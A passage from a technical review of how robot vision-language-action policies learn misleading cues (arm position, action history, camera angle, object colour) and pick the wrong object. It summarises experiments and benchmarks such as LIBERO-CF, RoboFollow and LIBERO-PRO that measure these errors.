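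Their simulated tests support this. In one task, the policy had to press a seven-digit code on buttons whose positions changed each time. They tried to estimate from the policy's internal features how many buttons it had pressed. The error in this estimate was larger on the policy's own runs than on the expert's, by 7.2 times for policies that predicted 10 steps at a time and 2.9 times for those that predicted 50. Then they trained the policy to report the correct count, which it needs for the task. It counted better on unseen expert runs, but its counting accuracy on its own runs fell from 86% to 18%, and its score on the task fell from 56% to 19%. The extra training target did not help on these runs because it could not add the histories missing from the training data.

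Plain history may have done poorly in Torne and colleagues' tests partly because of their training recipe. Mark and colleagues found that freezing the image-processing part after training on single images lowered the score on the code task from 55.5% to 43.5%.

Big Picture Policies (BPP) shows the policy the current images and a few key frames from the past. Once a second, a vision-language model, Gemini 3 Pro, answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the hand has just picked up a mug. When the answer changes from no to yes, the system stores that frame. The model takes three to five seconds to answer, so in training the policy receives no key frame less than three seconds old. If the robot fails to grasp an object three times, the system stores no key frames of those attempts, so the policy's input still looks like the demonstrations.

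Mark and colleagues tested four tasks on a real two-armed robot:

| Task | Current image | Plain history | Past-token prediction | BPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search six drawers for keys | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Swap two mugs at a coffee machine | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack and restack coloured pieces | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

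The last row gives the average share of the task completed. BPP and past-token prediction each finished the whole puzzle in only two of 18 trials. Past-token prediction clearly helped with the mugs and the puzzle. Mark and colleagues explain that it helps when a policy must know the state of the task to reconstruct its past movements. In the puzzle, the policy must know which pieces it has already moved, both to reconstruct its past arm positions and to choose the next piece. In the drawer search, however, the arm pulls back in the same way after finding an empty drawer and after failing to open one. A hand leaving the marshmallow bowl likewise follows the same path whether the hand is full or empty. In both cases, the policy can reconstruct the movement without knowing the state of the task.

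They worked out this condition after seeing the results, and meeting it does not guarantee a gain. In the simulated code tasks, the robot's past movements show which buttons it has pressed, yet past-token prediction did about as well as plain history. Mark and colleagues add that past-token prediction may do harm when a demonstrator picks lemons off a table in an arbitrary order, because predicting past movements then means memorising which lemons that person happened to pick.

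Plain history performed as well as BPP on the mug task when demonstrations increased from 200 towards 900, although the first additions made it worse. This fits Spencer and colleagues' view that enough data can fix causal confusion, but 900 demonstrations is a lot for swapping two mugs, and *Workspace Models* (2026) calls plain history infeasible because robot data are usually scarce. BPP also needs someone to choose the right key events and the vision-language model to spot them. The model sometimes mistook an empty-handed drop for a successful scoop, so the robot pressed the button too early. With perfect key frames, the success rate on the mug task rose from 60% to 70%. *DSSP* (2026) compresses the whole history into a summary trained to preserve whatever matters for the future, so no one has to choose events.

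### The arm's position as a cue

A policy without history can still rely on its arm's current position. Suppose a pen lies on a table 80 cm high in every demonstration, so the fingers always close at a height of 81 cm. The rules "close when the pen is between the fingers" and "close at 81 cm" fit the demonstrations equally well. On a table 72 cm high, a policy that learned the second rule would close the gripper 8 cm above the pen. On a table 90 cm high, it would drive the hand into the tabletop, toward a point 9 cm below the surface.

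Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a real arm in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* They fine-tuned pi-0 on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen in a holder, all at a table height of 80 cm, and then changed the height. Each cell gives successes out of 30 trials.

| Version of the policy | 80 cm | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives the arm's position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
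| Same, with the reading shifted by hand to match the table | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Trained with random errors of up to 5 cm in the height reading | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| Receives no arm position | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| Receives no arm position, has two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 29 or 30 | 29 |

The second row is the most direct evidence that the position reading causes the failure, because only the reading differs from the row above. Adding random errors to the reading during training makes it less useful, so the policy relies more on its cameras, but this only partly fixes the problem. Removing the reading works better. Across several real tasks, it raised the average success rate from 0% to 85% at new table heights and from 6% to 64% when the target moved sideways. At the original positions, the policies did about as well without the reading.

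Removing this input works only under two conditions. First, the policy must output hand movements relative to the hand's current position. With absolute positions or joint angles, success in the new layouts was zero, since the same turn of the elbow moves the hand differently from different poses. Second, the cameras must show everything relevant to the task. With only an overhead camera, success at new heights was 22%. Once the wrist had two wide-angle cameras, removing the overhead camera raised success on a 100 cm high table from 0% to 100%. The overhead image changes with the layout, while a wrist camera approaching the pen sees much the same thing as in training. Zhao, Lu and colleagues also report that a new background may require retraining, and that on two-armed robots the idle arm sometimes moved unexpectedly.

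Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReViP*, found that withholding the position input reduced performance much more. They closed a real robot's gripper too early, so that its joint readings matched a grasp while the cameras showed the cup still on the table. In 46 of 50 trials, pi-0 carried on to the destination with an empty gripper. Setting the position input to zero reduced this to 17 trials, but also lowered the success rate in normal use from 70% to 40%. Zeroing an input is harsher than training without it, because a policy trained on real readings may treat zeros as an unusual pose, and this could explain part of the larger drop. Their remedy keeps the position input and strengthens the visual signal by using a separate vision-language model to describe the stage of the task.

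Other studies find a small benefit from giving the model the arm's position. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained versions of pi-0.5 on 45 simulated kitchen tasks. The version without arm position succeeded in 54.6% of trials, and five ways of supplying it added 1.1 to 3.1 percentage points. Only the largest gain, from writing the position into the text prompt, was statistically distinguishable from zero. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) reports gains of at most 1.3 points, and its model omits the position. These benchmarks mostly measure the benefit in familiar conditions, so they provide little evidence about what happens when, for example, a table is 10 cm higher.

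Where the reading enters the network may matter too. *VLANeXt Family* (2026) got the best results by feeding the reading into the vision-language model. It suggests that feeding it directly to the part that generates movements weakens the influence of images and instructions, and attributes the 2025 results to that design. *Recovering the View* (2026) hides the whole reading at random during training but always supplies it when the robot is in use.

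Recent positions can also be useful. On simulated tasks with two or three stages, Zhao, Chen and colleagues raised success from 28.2% to 39.0% by giving the part of the model that generates movements eight successive arm positions. Copying the current position into all eight slots gave only 30.8%, so the benefit came mainly from the arm's path. Longer histories of up to 96 positions reduced success, especially on knobs and switches.

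### From a repeated movement to the wrong object

Suppose the ketchup always stood 30 cm from the left end of the counter and the mustard 45 cm. A policy that stops its hand at 30 cm fetches the ketchup until someone swaps the bottles, and then it fetches the mustard. Adding random errors of 5 cm to the position readings in training might not prevent this, because the policy could still distinguish two places 15 cm apart.

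The evidence for each link in this chain comes from different experiments. The 2020 to 2022 studies show simulated bodies that fall or never start, and cars that brake late or never pull away from a stop, but none of them involves choosing an object. In the height tests, an arm follows its old path and fails to grasp the only pen on the table. Li and colleagues' robot moved to the right place with an empty gripper, and Mark and colleagues' marshmallow robot, given plain history, sometimes made the dropping movement without holding anything. These arms were replaying a movement, which is how a robot would pick up the wrong bottle, but the tests did not include a wrong bottle.

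The robots in Torne and colleagues' tests handled the wrong object because their policies had no history and so could not tell which mug was the old one. Removing history to stop a policy from copying its recent movements can therefore cause wrong-object errors in tasks that depend on memory.

The closest evidence comes from a swap test by Zhang and colleagues, in which most VLAs grasped whatever stood where the requested object had been. The test shows the wrong grasp, but the cue could have been the instruction or the scene as easily as the arm's position. Li and colleagues include such swaps in a simulated benchmark, along with dropped objects and moved targets. Their method beat pi-0 by 26% on the whole benchmark, but that figure combines wrong grasps with other failures.

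A direct test would combine the two designs by swapping the bottles, then shifting the arm's position reading by 15 cm without altering the camera images. If the hand lands 15 cm away from where it went before, the position reading is steering it.

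## How do demonstrations teach a robot the wrong visual cues?

Withholding a robot's position reading and history does not remove misleading cues from the camera image, such as the camera angle, the tablecloth or the colour of an object. These cues enter the training data through the way people collect demonstrations. A laboratory typically fixes its cameras in place, picks a handful of tasks and records them all on the same table. Large datasets combine many such collections, and the largest open dataset, Open X-Embodiment (OXE), holds over a million recorded episodes.

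In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues used a simulator called SIMPLER to test three policies trained on OXE. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke instead. The spoon task comes from Bridge, one of OXE's collections, while the Coke task occurs only in another, RT-1.

The collections have little in common. Xing and colleagues examined 27 of them, containing 182,158 different tasks, and found only 165 tasks that appear in more than one collection. Only 13 of the 351 possible pairs of collections share any task. The collections' images also form separate clusters, whereas those of ordinary image datasets overlap.

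The demonstrations within each collection also vary little. Xing and colleagues' diversity score compares the first images of pairs of demonstrations, and it is low when many pairs look alike. Even DROID, a recent collection that aimed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude below the image datasets. The score is exponential, so the real gap in variety is smaller than those orders of magnitude suggest. For example, increasing the distance between every pair of images from 0.5 to 1 on the researchers' scale would raise the score from about 150 to nearly 500 million.

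### How strongly does the camera angle predict the task?

Xing and colleagues divide everything that varies between demonstrations into relevant factors, u, and irrelevant factors, v. The relevant factors determine the right action y. They include the instruction and the position of the target. The irrelevant ones, such as the background and the camera angle, add nothing once u is known:

p(y | u, v) = p(y | u).

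A policy has learned a shortcut if its actions depend on v even when u stays the same. This is more likely when u and v are statistically dependent in the training data, for example when the cup always appears from the left and the bowl always from the right.

To measure the dependence, the researchers use entropy and mutual information. Entropy, H, is the uncertainty about a quantity in bits: 0 bits if it never changes, 1 bit for two equally likely options and 3 bits for eight. Mutual information, I(u, v), is the number of bits of uncertainty about u that knowing v removes. The normalised version,

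2·I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v)),

runs from 0, when the two are independent, to 1, when each determines the other.

Now take two collections of equal weight that share no objects and no camera angles, and suppose that u and v are independent within each collection. Knowing the camera angle then reveals which collection a demonstration came from, which is worth 1 bit, and nothing else. So I(u, v) = 1. The entropy of u in the combined data is the average of its entropies in the two collections, plus 1 bit for which collection it is, and the same goes for v. If C is the sum of the four entropies within the collections, then H(u) + H(v) = C/2 + 2, and the normalised mutual information is

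2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4).

If each collection has one object and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the result is 1, so the camera angle predicts the object perfectly. If each has two equally likely objects and two equally likely viewpoints, all four entropies are 1 bit, so C is 4 and the result is 0.5. With eight equally likely objects and eight equally likely viewpoints in each, C is 12 and the result is 0.25.

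The camera angle still reveals the collection in all three cases, because I(u, v) stays at 1 bit. The cases differ in how much more information the policy needs to identify the object. With eight objects per collection, a view from the left rules out the other collection's objects but leaves eight candidates, and the policy has to use the instruction to choose among them.

The reasoning behind the two-collection formula also extends to more collections. With 27 equally weighted collections that share nothing, the camera angle gives about 4.75 bits (log₂ 27) instead of 1. If each collection has eight objects and eight viewpoints, the result is 0.61 instead of 0.25, so combining more separate collections can make the problem worse.

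The assumption of independence within a collection is less reliable. Xing and colleagues call it approximately valid, but they found exceptions in OXE. In a Berkeley collection, the background changed as people moved about, and the task changed at the same times. In one from Carnegie Mellon, each scene had its own tasks. Such a collection behaves like several smaller ones. In a third collection, Language Table, only the lighting changed occasionally, regardless of the task, and this created no shortcut.

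### What overlap does

The correlation weakens if the collections share objects or viewpoints. Xing and colleagues measure the overlap with a number, here called S, that adds up the shares of each collection's demonstrations that use a shared object and the shares that use a shared viewpoint. It runs from 0 to 4, and the normalised mutual information is then at most

(4 − S) / (C + 4 − S).

Suppose one collection shows a cup from the left and another shows a bowl from the right. Each then adds as many demonstrations as it already has, all with the same jug. Half of each collection now uses a shared object, so S is 1. Each collection has two equally likely objects and one viewpoint, so C is 2. The bound is 3/5 = 0.6. The exact value is 0.4, down from 1 without the jug.

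The bound holds only if the shared items are equally common in both collections, a condition that the paper does not state. If both collections show a cup and a bowl from the left and from the right, S is 4 and the bound is 0. But if one collection shows the cup 90% of the time and films from the left 90% of the time, and the other shows the bowl 90% of the time and films from the right 90% of the time, then 82% of the cup demonstrations come from the left, and the true value is about 0.32. A few demonstrations from the other side would therefore not be enough to break the correlation.

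### Why a policy might prefer the camera angle

Xing and colleagues suggest that when the camera angle and the instruction both predict the right action, a policy will favour whichever differs more between collections. The instructions in OXE are similar, since many ask the robot to pick something up or open something, but the images differ greatly. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) also attributes shortcuts to irrelevant features being easier to learn than relevant ones, even where the relevant ones predict the action better.

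Xing and colleagues support the idea with the first training step of a linear model, and an invented example shows how the effect can last. Suppose the instruction u is +1 or −1, the camera angle v is +10 or −10, the right action is +1 or −1, and all three always have the same sign. A linear policy outputs w₁u + w₂v. If the weights start at zero and training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error, w₂ grows ten times as fast as w₁. The weights settle at 1/101 and 10/101, which fits the data perfectly, but the camera angle supplies 99% of the output. When the instruction is +1 and the camera angle is −10, the policy outputs −0.98, very close to the wrong action, −1.

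Real policies are not linear, and engineers usually rescale their inputs, so this remains a hypothesis about OXE.

### Tests in simulation

To test the effects of variety and overlap, Xing and colleagues used the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, in which an arm puts a bowl on a plate. They removed the second bowl from the scenes, so the tasks differed only in where the bowl started and in the matching instruction. They built two collections of demonstrations, with 200 per task, and gave each collection its own starting positions and range of camera angles. In the test, they filmed the tasks of one collection from the camera angles of the other.

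People watched the videos and gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 if the arm clearly did what was paired with that camera angle in training, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, such as heading for a midway point, and 0 if it followed the instruction, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers tested three policies: pi-0, fine-tuned from its pretrained weights; MiniVLA, a VLA with under a billion parameters; and Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction.

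All three policies went from never succeeding to sometimes succeeding when each collection covered a wider range of angles, or when the two ranges moved closer together. Their shortcut scores fell first, so they stopped going to the wrong place before they could do the task. More starting positions for the bowl also reduced the shortcut in the two policies that receive instructions, but not in Diffusion Policy.

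These results show the direction of the effect but not how common it is, because the researchers chose camera angles around the point where each policy's behaviour changed. The scene also had only one bowl, so the arm mistakenly reached for an empty place rather than another object.

Other groups have reproduced the viewpoint shortcut. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, report zero success and a shortcut score of 0.73 for their baseline VLA. When they swapped the training pairings of target colour and camera angle on a real arm, the baseline followed the command in 29.7% of trials and had a shortcut score of 47.2%. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, found the same shortcut in more policies, although some policies trained on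 the same data did not learn it.

Adding camera viewpoints helps only if each task appears from many of them. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten by giving each of the ten tasks its own, MiniVLA's success in the swapped test dropped to zero. The change raised the normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task from 0.46, with five tasks per viewpoint, to 1, because the camera angle now identified the task exactly.

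### Tests and repairs on a real arm

Xing and colleagues then fine-tuned pi-0 for a real AgileX PIPER arm with two cameras. They recorded 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, all from the left camera, and 20 of placing a snack bag on the plate, all from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. In the test, they swapped the cameras and ran ten trials of each task.

One attempted repair added demonstrations of a third task, placing paper in a basket, filmed with both cameras. The other added no new demonstrations and instead used an image model called ZeroNVS to generate a version of every recorded image as it would look from the other camera.

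| Training data | Shortcut score | Success rate with swapped cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Each task from one camera | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Plus a third object, from both cameras | 0 | 0.75 |
| Plus generated images from the other camera | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Adding the third object removed the shortcut even though nobody had demonstrated either original task from the other camera. The arm no longer did the wrong task, so the remaining quarter of trials failed for some other reason. The comparison didn't include a test with the same number of extra demonstrations of the original pairings, so it can't rule out that more data alone helped, though the theory predicts it would not have. There were few trials, but a rise from about 4 successes in 20 to 15 is too large to put down to chance.

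The generated images worked less well, but they need nobody to operate the robot.

When collections differ in their objects, software can swap the objects in the images instead. In a second experiment with the same arm, the training data showed one fruit at a time, either a banana on a yellow tablecloth from the left camera or a watermelon with no tablecloth from the right. The test put both fruits on the table and asked for the one that had not appeared with that background and camera in training. The researchers then edited the training images, cutting out the target, filling in the background, pasting another object in its place and putting the original object elsewhere as a distractor. A recorded movement toward a banana now ended at a watermelon, with a banana nearby. The shortcut score fell from 0.8 to 0.25.

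In SIMPLER, the same method used 242 successful runs from the Bridge and RT-1 scenes. It lowered the score only from 1.0 to 0.68, so the policy still did the wrong task in most trials. The researchers used a simplified way of editing the images. They checked only whether the policy tried the right task and report no success rates for either test.

Sometimes rebalancing the existing demonstrations is enough. The book-pulling robot described earlier had to work in front of a white background, which in training had mostly appeared with the horizontal pull. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* describes Cupid, a method that estimates which demonstrations cause failures. Cupid identified the horizontal pulls in front of the white background, and after rebalancing, the policy succeeded in 84% of trials. A rival method, which compares the situations in failed and successful runs,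 instead picked out the book stacked on top, which was present when the robot failed but didn't cause the failures.

### Colour or position?

In the real-arm tests, the camera angle was separate from the objects, but an object's colour and its usual place are harder to separate. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* separates them in a simulated coffee-making task with a red and a blue object, one above the other. Some instructions name a colour and others a place, "top" or "bottom". In training, the red object was at the bottom, so "red" went with a downward movement. In the test, the red object was on top. Instructions that name a place were also tested with an unfamiliar layout. All the objects and places had appeared in training, so the test required no new movements.

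The table gives the percentage of trials in which each policy grasped the correct object. The first three rows show what simple rules would score.

| Rule or policy | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the named object | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make the movement that went with the word in training | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Always take the top object | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
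| GR00T N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| pi-0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

GR00T N1.6 almost exactly matches the rule that ties each word to a movement. It scored 5% on colours, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have been using the word "red" to choose the wrong object. Being-H0.5 is closer to the rule of taking the top object. Its 95% score on "red" would, on its own, suggest that it understood colour, but it scored only 30% on "bottom" and 45% on "blue".

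Pi-0.5 fits none of the rules and often stopped early. The researchers suggest that the word "red" prompted a downward movement while the image prompted an upward one, and that the two cancelled out, but they did not test this. All the figures are multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 trials per cell, so most of pi-0.5's scores could be due to chance. The policies also differ in training as well as design. When the researchers fine-tuned GR00T N1.6, they froze the part that interprets images and instructions, because training the whole model had damaged abilities it already had.

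The number of objects can also mislead a policy. In a food-packing task from the same benchmark, every demonstration started with two burgers on the table, and the person packed one of them before the fries. A single burger on the table therefore always meant the fries came next. When the task started with only one burger, the policies skipped it and went for the fries.

In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared cues across six policies, also in simulation. They trained each policy on fixed pairs, such as red cubes and blue cups, and then gave it an instruction that nothing in the scene matched, such as "grasp the red cup" with only a red cube and a blue cup on the table. Taking the cube meant following colour, and taking the cup meant following object type. All six policies followed colour more often than type. Pi-0.5 did so in about 79% of the trials in which it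 took one of the two objects. All six also followed colour more often than location, though only narrowly for GR00T N1.7, at about 54%. Size was the weakest cue for most policies.

Qi and colleagues' test of colour against location shows that the colour word strongly influences these policies, but not whether they use it to find something red. The red cube still stood on the left, its place in training, so a policy that had only learned to go left when it received the word "red" would have counted as following colour. The result therefore may not contradict the coffee test, in which GR00T N1.6 ignored colour.

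### Which shortcuts do large datasets teach?

Xing and colleagues show that policies trained on OXE contain shortcuts and that the structure of the data can produce them. They say they did not identify which correlations those policies use or which are strongest. When the policies went for a Coke can instead of a spoon, they may have been responding to the table, the camera angle, the look of the arm or the can itself, and the test does not separate these. The shortcut is known in the controlled experiments because the researchers introduced it deliberately.

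Their analysis of OXE also covers mainly what the first image and the instruction show. It doesn't measure how much the targets' positions or the ways of grasping them vary. They did not test their image-editing methods on all of OXE, which would take a lot of computation and might produce images with errors.

They also cite as support some strong policies that avoid OXE's weaknesses. RT-X used only 11 of OXE's collections, and pi-0.5 and Gemini Robotics rely mostly on other data, in which the developers deliberately kept some factors fixed and varied others. These policies differ from their rivals in many other ways, so their success is weak evidence that the data made the difference. Pi-0.5 also still used shortcuts despite careful data collection, at least after fine-tuning on LIBERO, where it grasped the tomato sauce when asked for BBQ sauce.

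## How often do robots take the wrong object, and how is it measured?

Researchers usually judge a policy by task success, the share of trials in which the robot completes the requested task. On LIBERO, Fang and colleagues measured success rates of 97.1% for OpenVLA-OFT, 96.9% for pi-0.5 and 94.2% for pi-0, which make picking up the wrong object look like a minor problem. They then repeated the tests without the instruction. The table gives the resulting success rates in per cent. LIBERO-Long is a set of longer tasks.

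| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2 | 98.2 | 10.0 | 85.0 | 69.1 |
| pi-0.5 | 68.2 | 56.6 | 10.2 | 71.6 | 51.7 |
| pi-0 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 3.4 | 15.6 | 18.5 |

Without an instruction naming the grocery item to fetch, OpenVLA-OFT still fetched the right one in 98.2% of LIBERO-Object trials, so the image must identify the task. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks start from the same scene, so the image can't show which one to do. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT and pi-0.5 scored almost exactly 10% there, which is what a policy would score if it always did the same task.

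*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that LIBERO's test tasks differ from its training tasks only in slightly shifted starting positions. *RoboFollow* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a starting scene reveals about the task using scene entropy, the uncertainty about the task that remains once the scene is known. LIBERO's four suites average 0.88 bits. LIBERO-Goal contributes 0.83 of that because its ten tasks, a quarter of the total, all share one scene, which gives the suite an entropy of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. In the other three suites, the starting scene nearly always identifies the task.

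Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, audited LIBERO and four other simulated benchmarks. They trained a small policy of about 90 million parameters that receives a code for each task instead of a written instruction. The code starts as random numbers and changes during training. On LIBERO, the policy scored 99.0% on Spatial, 100% on Object, 98.8% on Goal and 92.4% on Long. The first three scores are within one point of the best published results. The same approach did much worse on two benchmarks with more varied scenes, scoring 60.4% on RoboTwin 2.0, where the best result was 95.8%, and 18.8% on RoboCasa, where the best was 79.2%.

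Jiang and colleagues add that a policy with a high score may still understand instructions, but the score doesn't distinguish it from one that doesn't. Removing the instruction is also inconclusive, since a policy that can succeed without the words may still use them when it has them. A counterfactual test is needed to find out whether it does.

### Asking for something else

The most direct counterfactual test is to keep the scene the same and request a different object in it. LIBERO-CF, Fang and colleagues' benchmark, does this with 50 new tasks in LIBERO's scenes. In some tasks the target had only ever been part of the background, and in others the policy never saw it in fine-tuning. Each policy gets 50 trials per task. A trial counts as correct contact if the gripper touches the requested object, whether or not the robot finishes the task. Fang and colleagues also count contact with the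 object from LIBERO's usual task in that scene. The figures are percentages of trials, averaged over four suites.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Touched usual object | Finished requested task | Finished usual task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| pi-0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| pi-0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 56.1 | 13.8 | 39.3 |

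All four policies touched the usual object more often than the one named in the instruction. The two contact columns overlap because a gripper can touch both objects in one trial, and in one suite pi-0's rates add up to 108%. Pi-0.5's 65.6% contact rate with the usual object is therefore not exactly the rate at which it took the wrong object, but the 60.9% of trials in which it completed the old task must be close to that rate.

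Rates also vary widely between the suites behind each average. Pi-0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials when that object had previously been a background object, but in only 6.0% of trials in the suite of alternative grocery items. X-VLA, a compact VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, has the best average only because of the longer tasks. It scored at most 27.3% on each of the other suites, so its rate on the longer tasks must have been about 98%.

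Pi-0.5 sometimes reached an object without completing the task, as GR00T N1.7 did on InstructMove. When it touched the usual object, it went on to complete the usual task about 93% of the time (60.9 out of 65.6). When it touched the requested object, it completed the requested task only about 43% of the time, because it had practised only the movements for the usual task. The success rate of 13.2% therefore understates how often it chose correctly. The contact rate can overstate it, since a gripper that brushes against the right object on its way elsewhere also counts as contact.

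LIBERO-CF alone can't show why the policy went to the usual object. To find out, Fang and colleagues removed that object from 15 of the tasks and gave the same instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, pi-0 and pi-0.5, correct contact rose from 39.0% to 64.4% and success from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the usual object had been drawing the robot away in many trials. Some of the gain may have come from there being fewer wrong objects to touch. Even with the usual object gone, OpenVLA-OFT still missed the requested one in 68% of trials, so the usual object's presence can't be its only problem.

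Fang and colleagues also tested pi-0.5, which kept lifting the middle cup, with other objects on the same real arm, running ten trials per instruction. The policy did well with cans of Coke, Sprite and Fanta, although the demonstrations favoured the Coke just as heavily. It went to the Coke in only one of the 20 trials that asked for another can. It made errors more often in a longer task, where it had to move a cup and then pour the named drink. When told to put only the apple on a tray, it often added the banana as well, as in the demonstrations.

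In another test, three identical cans of corn stood on a table, on a plate and in a bowl, and the demonstrations mostly showed the can on the table. When asked for one of the other two, Pi-0.5 took the wrong can in seven of 20 trials. Fang and colleagues count these errors as evidence of visual shortcuts, but their breakdown shows that the model never took the can on the table and instead confused the plate with the bowl. That looks more like ordinary trouble with the words or the image than a bias towards the object shown in most demonstrations. A simple count of wrong objects would not distinguish these errors from those with the white cups.

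### Moving the target

A second kind of test keeps the instruction the same and moves the object, which can catch a policy that has learned to associate an object's name with a location. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) ran this test in simulation with an apple, an orange, a Rubik's cube, a mug and a marker. Every instruction was to grasp one of the five, so the skill stayed the same and only the target object varied.

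They scored each trial in three ways. Success means that the robot holds the requested object at the end. "Grasp-anything" means that it held some object at some point. Reach means that the hand finishes within 5 cm of the requested object. In one experiment, SmolVLA trained with each object in three of five regions of the table, and the test put the objects in the two regions they had never occupied. It had seen every object and every region, but not those combinations. These are percentages of 100 trials:

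| Placement | Success | Grasped anything | Reached requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations | 44 | 57 | 100 |
| New combinations | 0 | 31 | 2 |

In the new combinations, the hand ended near the right object in two trials and grasped something in 31, so nearly all of those grasps must have been of the wrong object. This is one of the clearest wrong-object results in the field, because nothing on the table was new and the objects had hardly moved within their regions. SmolVLA had learned to find the mug only in its three usual places.

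The same study also spread the objects over larger and larger areas, retraining the models at each stage. With each object confined to a region of 4 by 6 cm, SmolVLA succeeded in 90% of trials. With regions of 12 by 16 cm, it succeeded in 41%, though it still reached the right object every time. With the objects anywhere in an area of 35 by 50 cm, SmolVLA succeeded in 2% of trials and reached the right object in 4%, while pi-0.5 succeeded in 6% and reached it in 16%. Emukpere and colleagues interpret this as a sound grasping skill that lacks guidance on where to go. The figures support that less well than the paper's title suggests. In the fully random layouts, SmolVLA grasped an object, right or wrong, in only 12% of trials and pi-0.5 in 15%. Even with a single object on the table, and so no choice to make, SmolVLA succeeded in just 15%. Both grasping and reaching the right object mostly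 failed, so the test with the new combinations better isolates the choice of object.

RoboFollow, a benchmark by Guo and colleagues, makes the instruction necessary during training. Each scene supports up to 16 tasks, and scene entropy is 3.78 bits, compared with 0.88 for LIBERO. They fine-tuned nine policies on 3,750 demonstrations. They split each task into stages and scored intent (whether the robot goes for the right object, place or movement) separately from execution (whether it completes that stage). A fifth of the credit depends on stopping once the task is done, so an intent score is not the share of trials in which the robot went for the right target.

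In one scene, instructions identify objects by their position relative to others, such as the one to the left of something, and the candidates look alike. Pi-0 had an intent score of 98.2% in the familiar layout and 0.0% after Guo and colleagues swapped the objects' positions. Pi-0.5 fell from 99.1% to 45.5%. Six of the nine policies scored exactly zero after the swap, although one of them, OpenVLA-OFT, had barely learned the scene even in the familiar layout. A policy that picked at random would sometimes be right, so a zero suggests that the policy goes to a particular wrong object, presumably whatever now stands where the target used to be. Pi-0.5's execution score after the swap was 43.8%, almost the same as its intent score, so nearly all of its loss came from choosing the wrong object.

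Moving the objects did less damage when they differed in colour, size and shape. Pi-0 and pi-0.5 both kept intent scores of 77.5%. In that scene, the models struggled with a new combination of familiar words, even though the objects stayed in place, and pi-0.5 dropped from 100% to 32.4%. In a small pilot on a real robot, pi-0.5 succeeded in 20 of 40 trials with instructions from its training and in 6 of 40 with new instructions about the same objects. Guo and colleagues warn that the two sets contain different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect harder movements.

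When a test moves the target object, the success rate alone doesn't show why a robot failed. In LIBERO-PRO, Zhou and colleagues shifted the objects' starting positions, and policies that had scored above 90% on the original LIBERO mostly fell to zero. Pi-0.5 did best, with a success rate of 0.38 on LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA and pi-0 scored zero. An arm that saw the object but fumbled it would also score zero. Zhou and colleagues' description of the arm's movement is better evidence, because even after small shifts, the arm moved to where the object used to be.

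### Nothing there to fetch

Zhou and colleagues removed the requested object, a bottle of salad dressing, without changing the instruction, and the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle normally stood. When they put a tin of alphabet soup there, the arm grasped the soup. They give these as illustrations and don't report how often each happened. Grasping at the empty spot is still strong evidence of a memorised movement, since there is no object in view to explain it. Grasping the soup is weaker evidence, because a policy might take the closest match to what it was asked for.

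Zhou and colleagues also replaced the instruction with strings such as "xxx", and the arm still fetched the salad dressing. That result needs more caution because of a correction to how LIBERO-PRO loaded its instructions. The next section covers the correction, along with trials that replace the target on real arms.

InstructMove reports that pi-0.5 reached for something in nearly every trial even when Zhao and colleagues named an object that wasn't there. It lifted something in 66 of 100 such trials and in 64 with no instruction, so naming an absent object didn't make it lift things less often. When they named a different visible object, it reached that object in 72 of 100 trials, about as often as it had reached the original target (74). Pi-0.5 evidently used the instruction to decide where to reach, but not whether to reach. Tests with absent objects can't show how a policy chooses between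 objects that are present, and a policy could pass every test with visible objects and still bring something when the requested object is missing.

The effect of an empty instruction depends on the training. On LIBERO, pi-0.5 kept more than half of its success without any words. After it was trained on RoboFollow's ambiguous scenes, emptying the instruction cut its average intent score from 55.7% to 12.3%. It did depend on the words there, but it still failed when familiar words came in new combinations. Guo and colleagues suggest that policies use the instruction as a label for a memorised task. If so, such policies would pass a test that only blanks out the instruction.

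### Look-alikes and clutter

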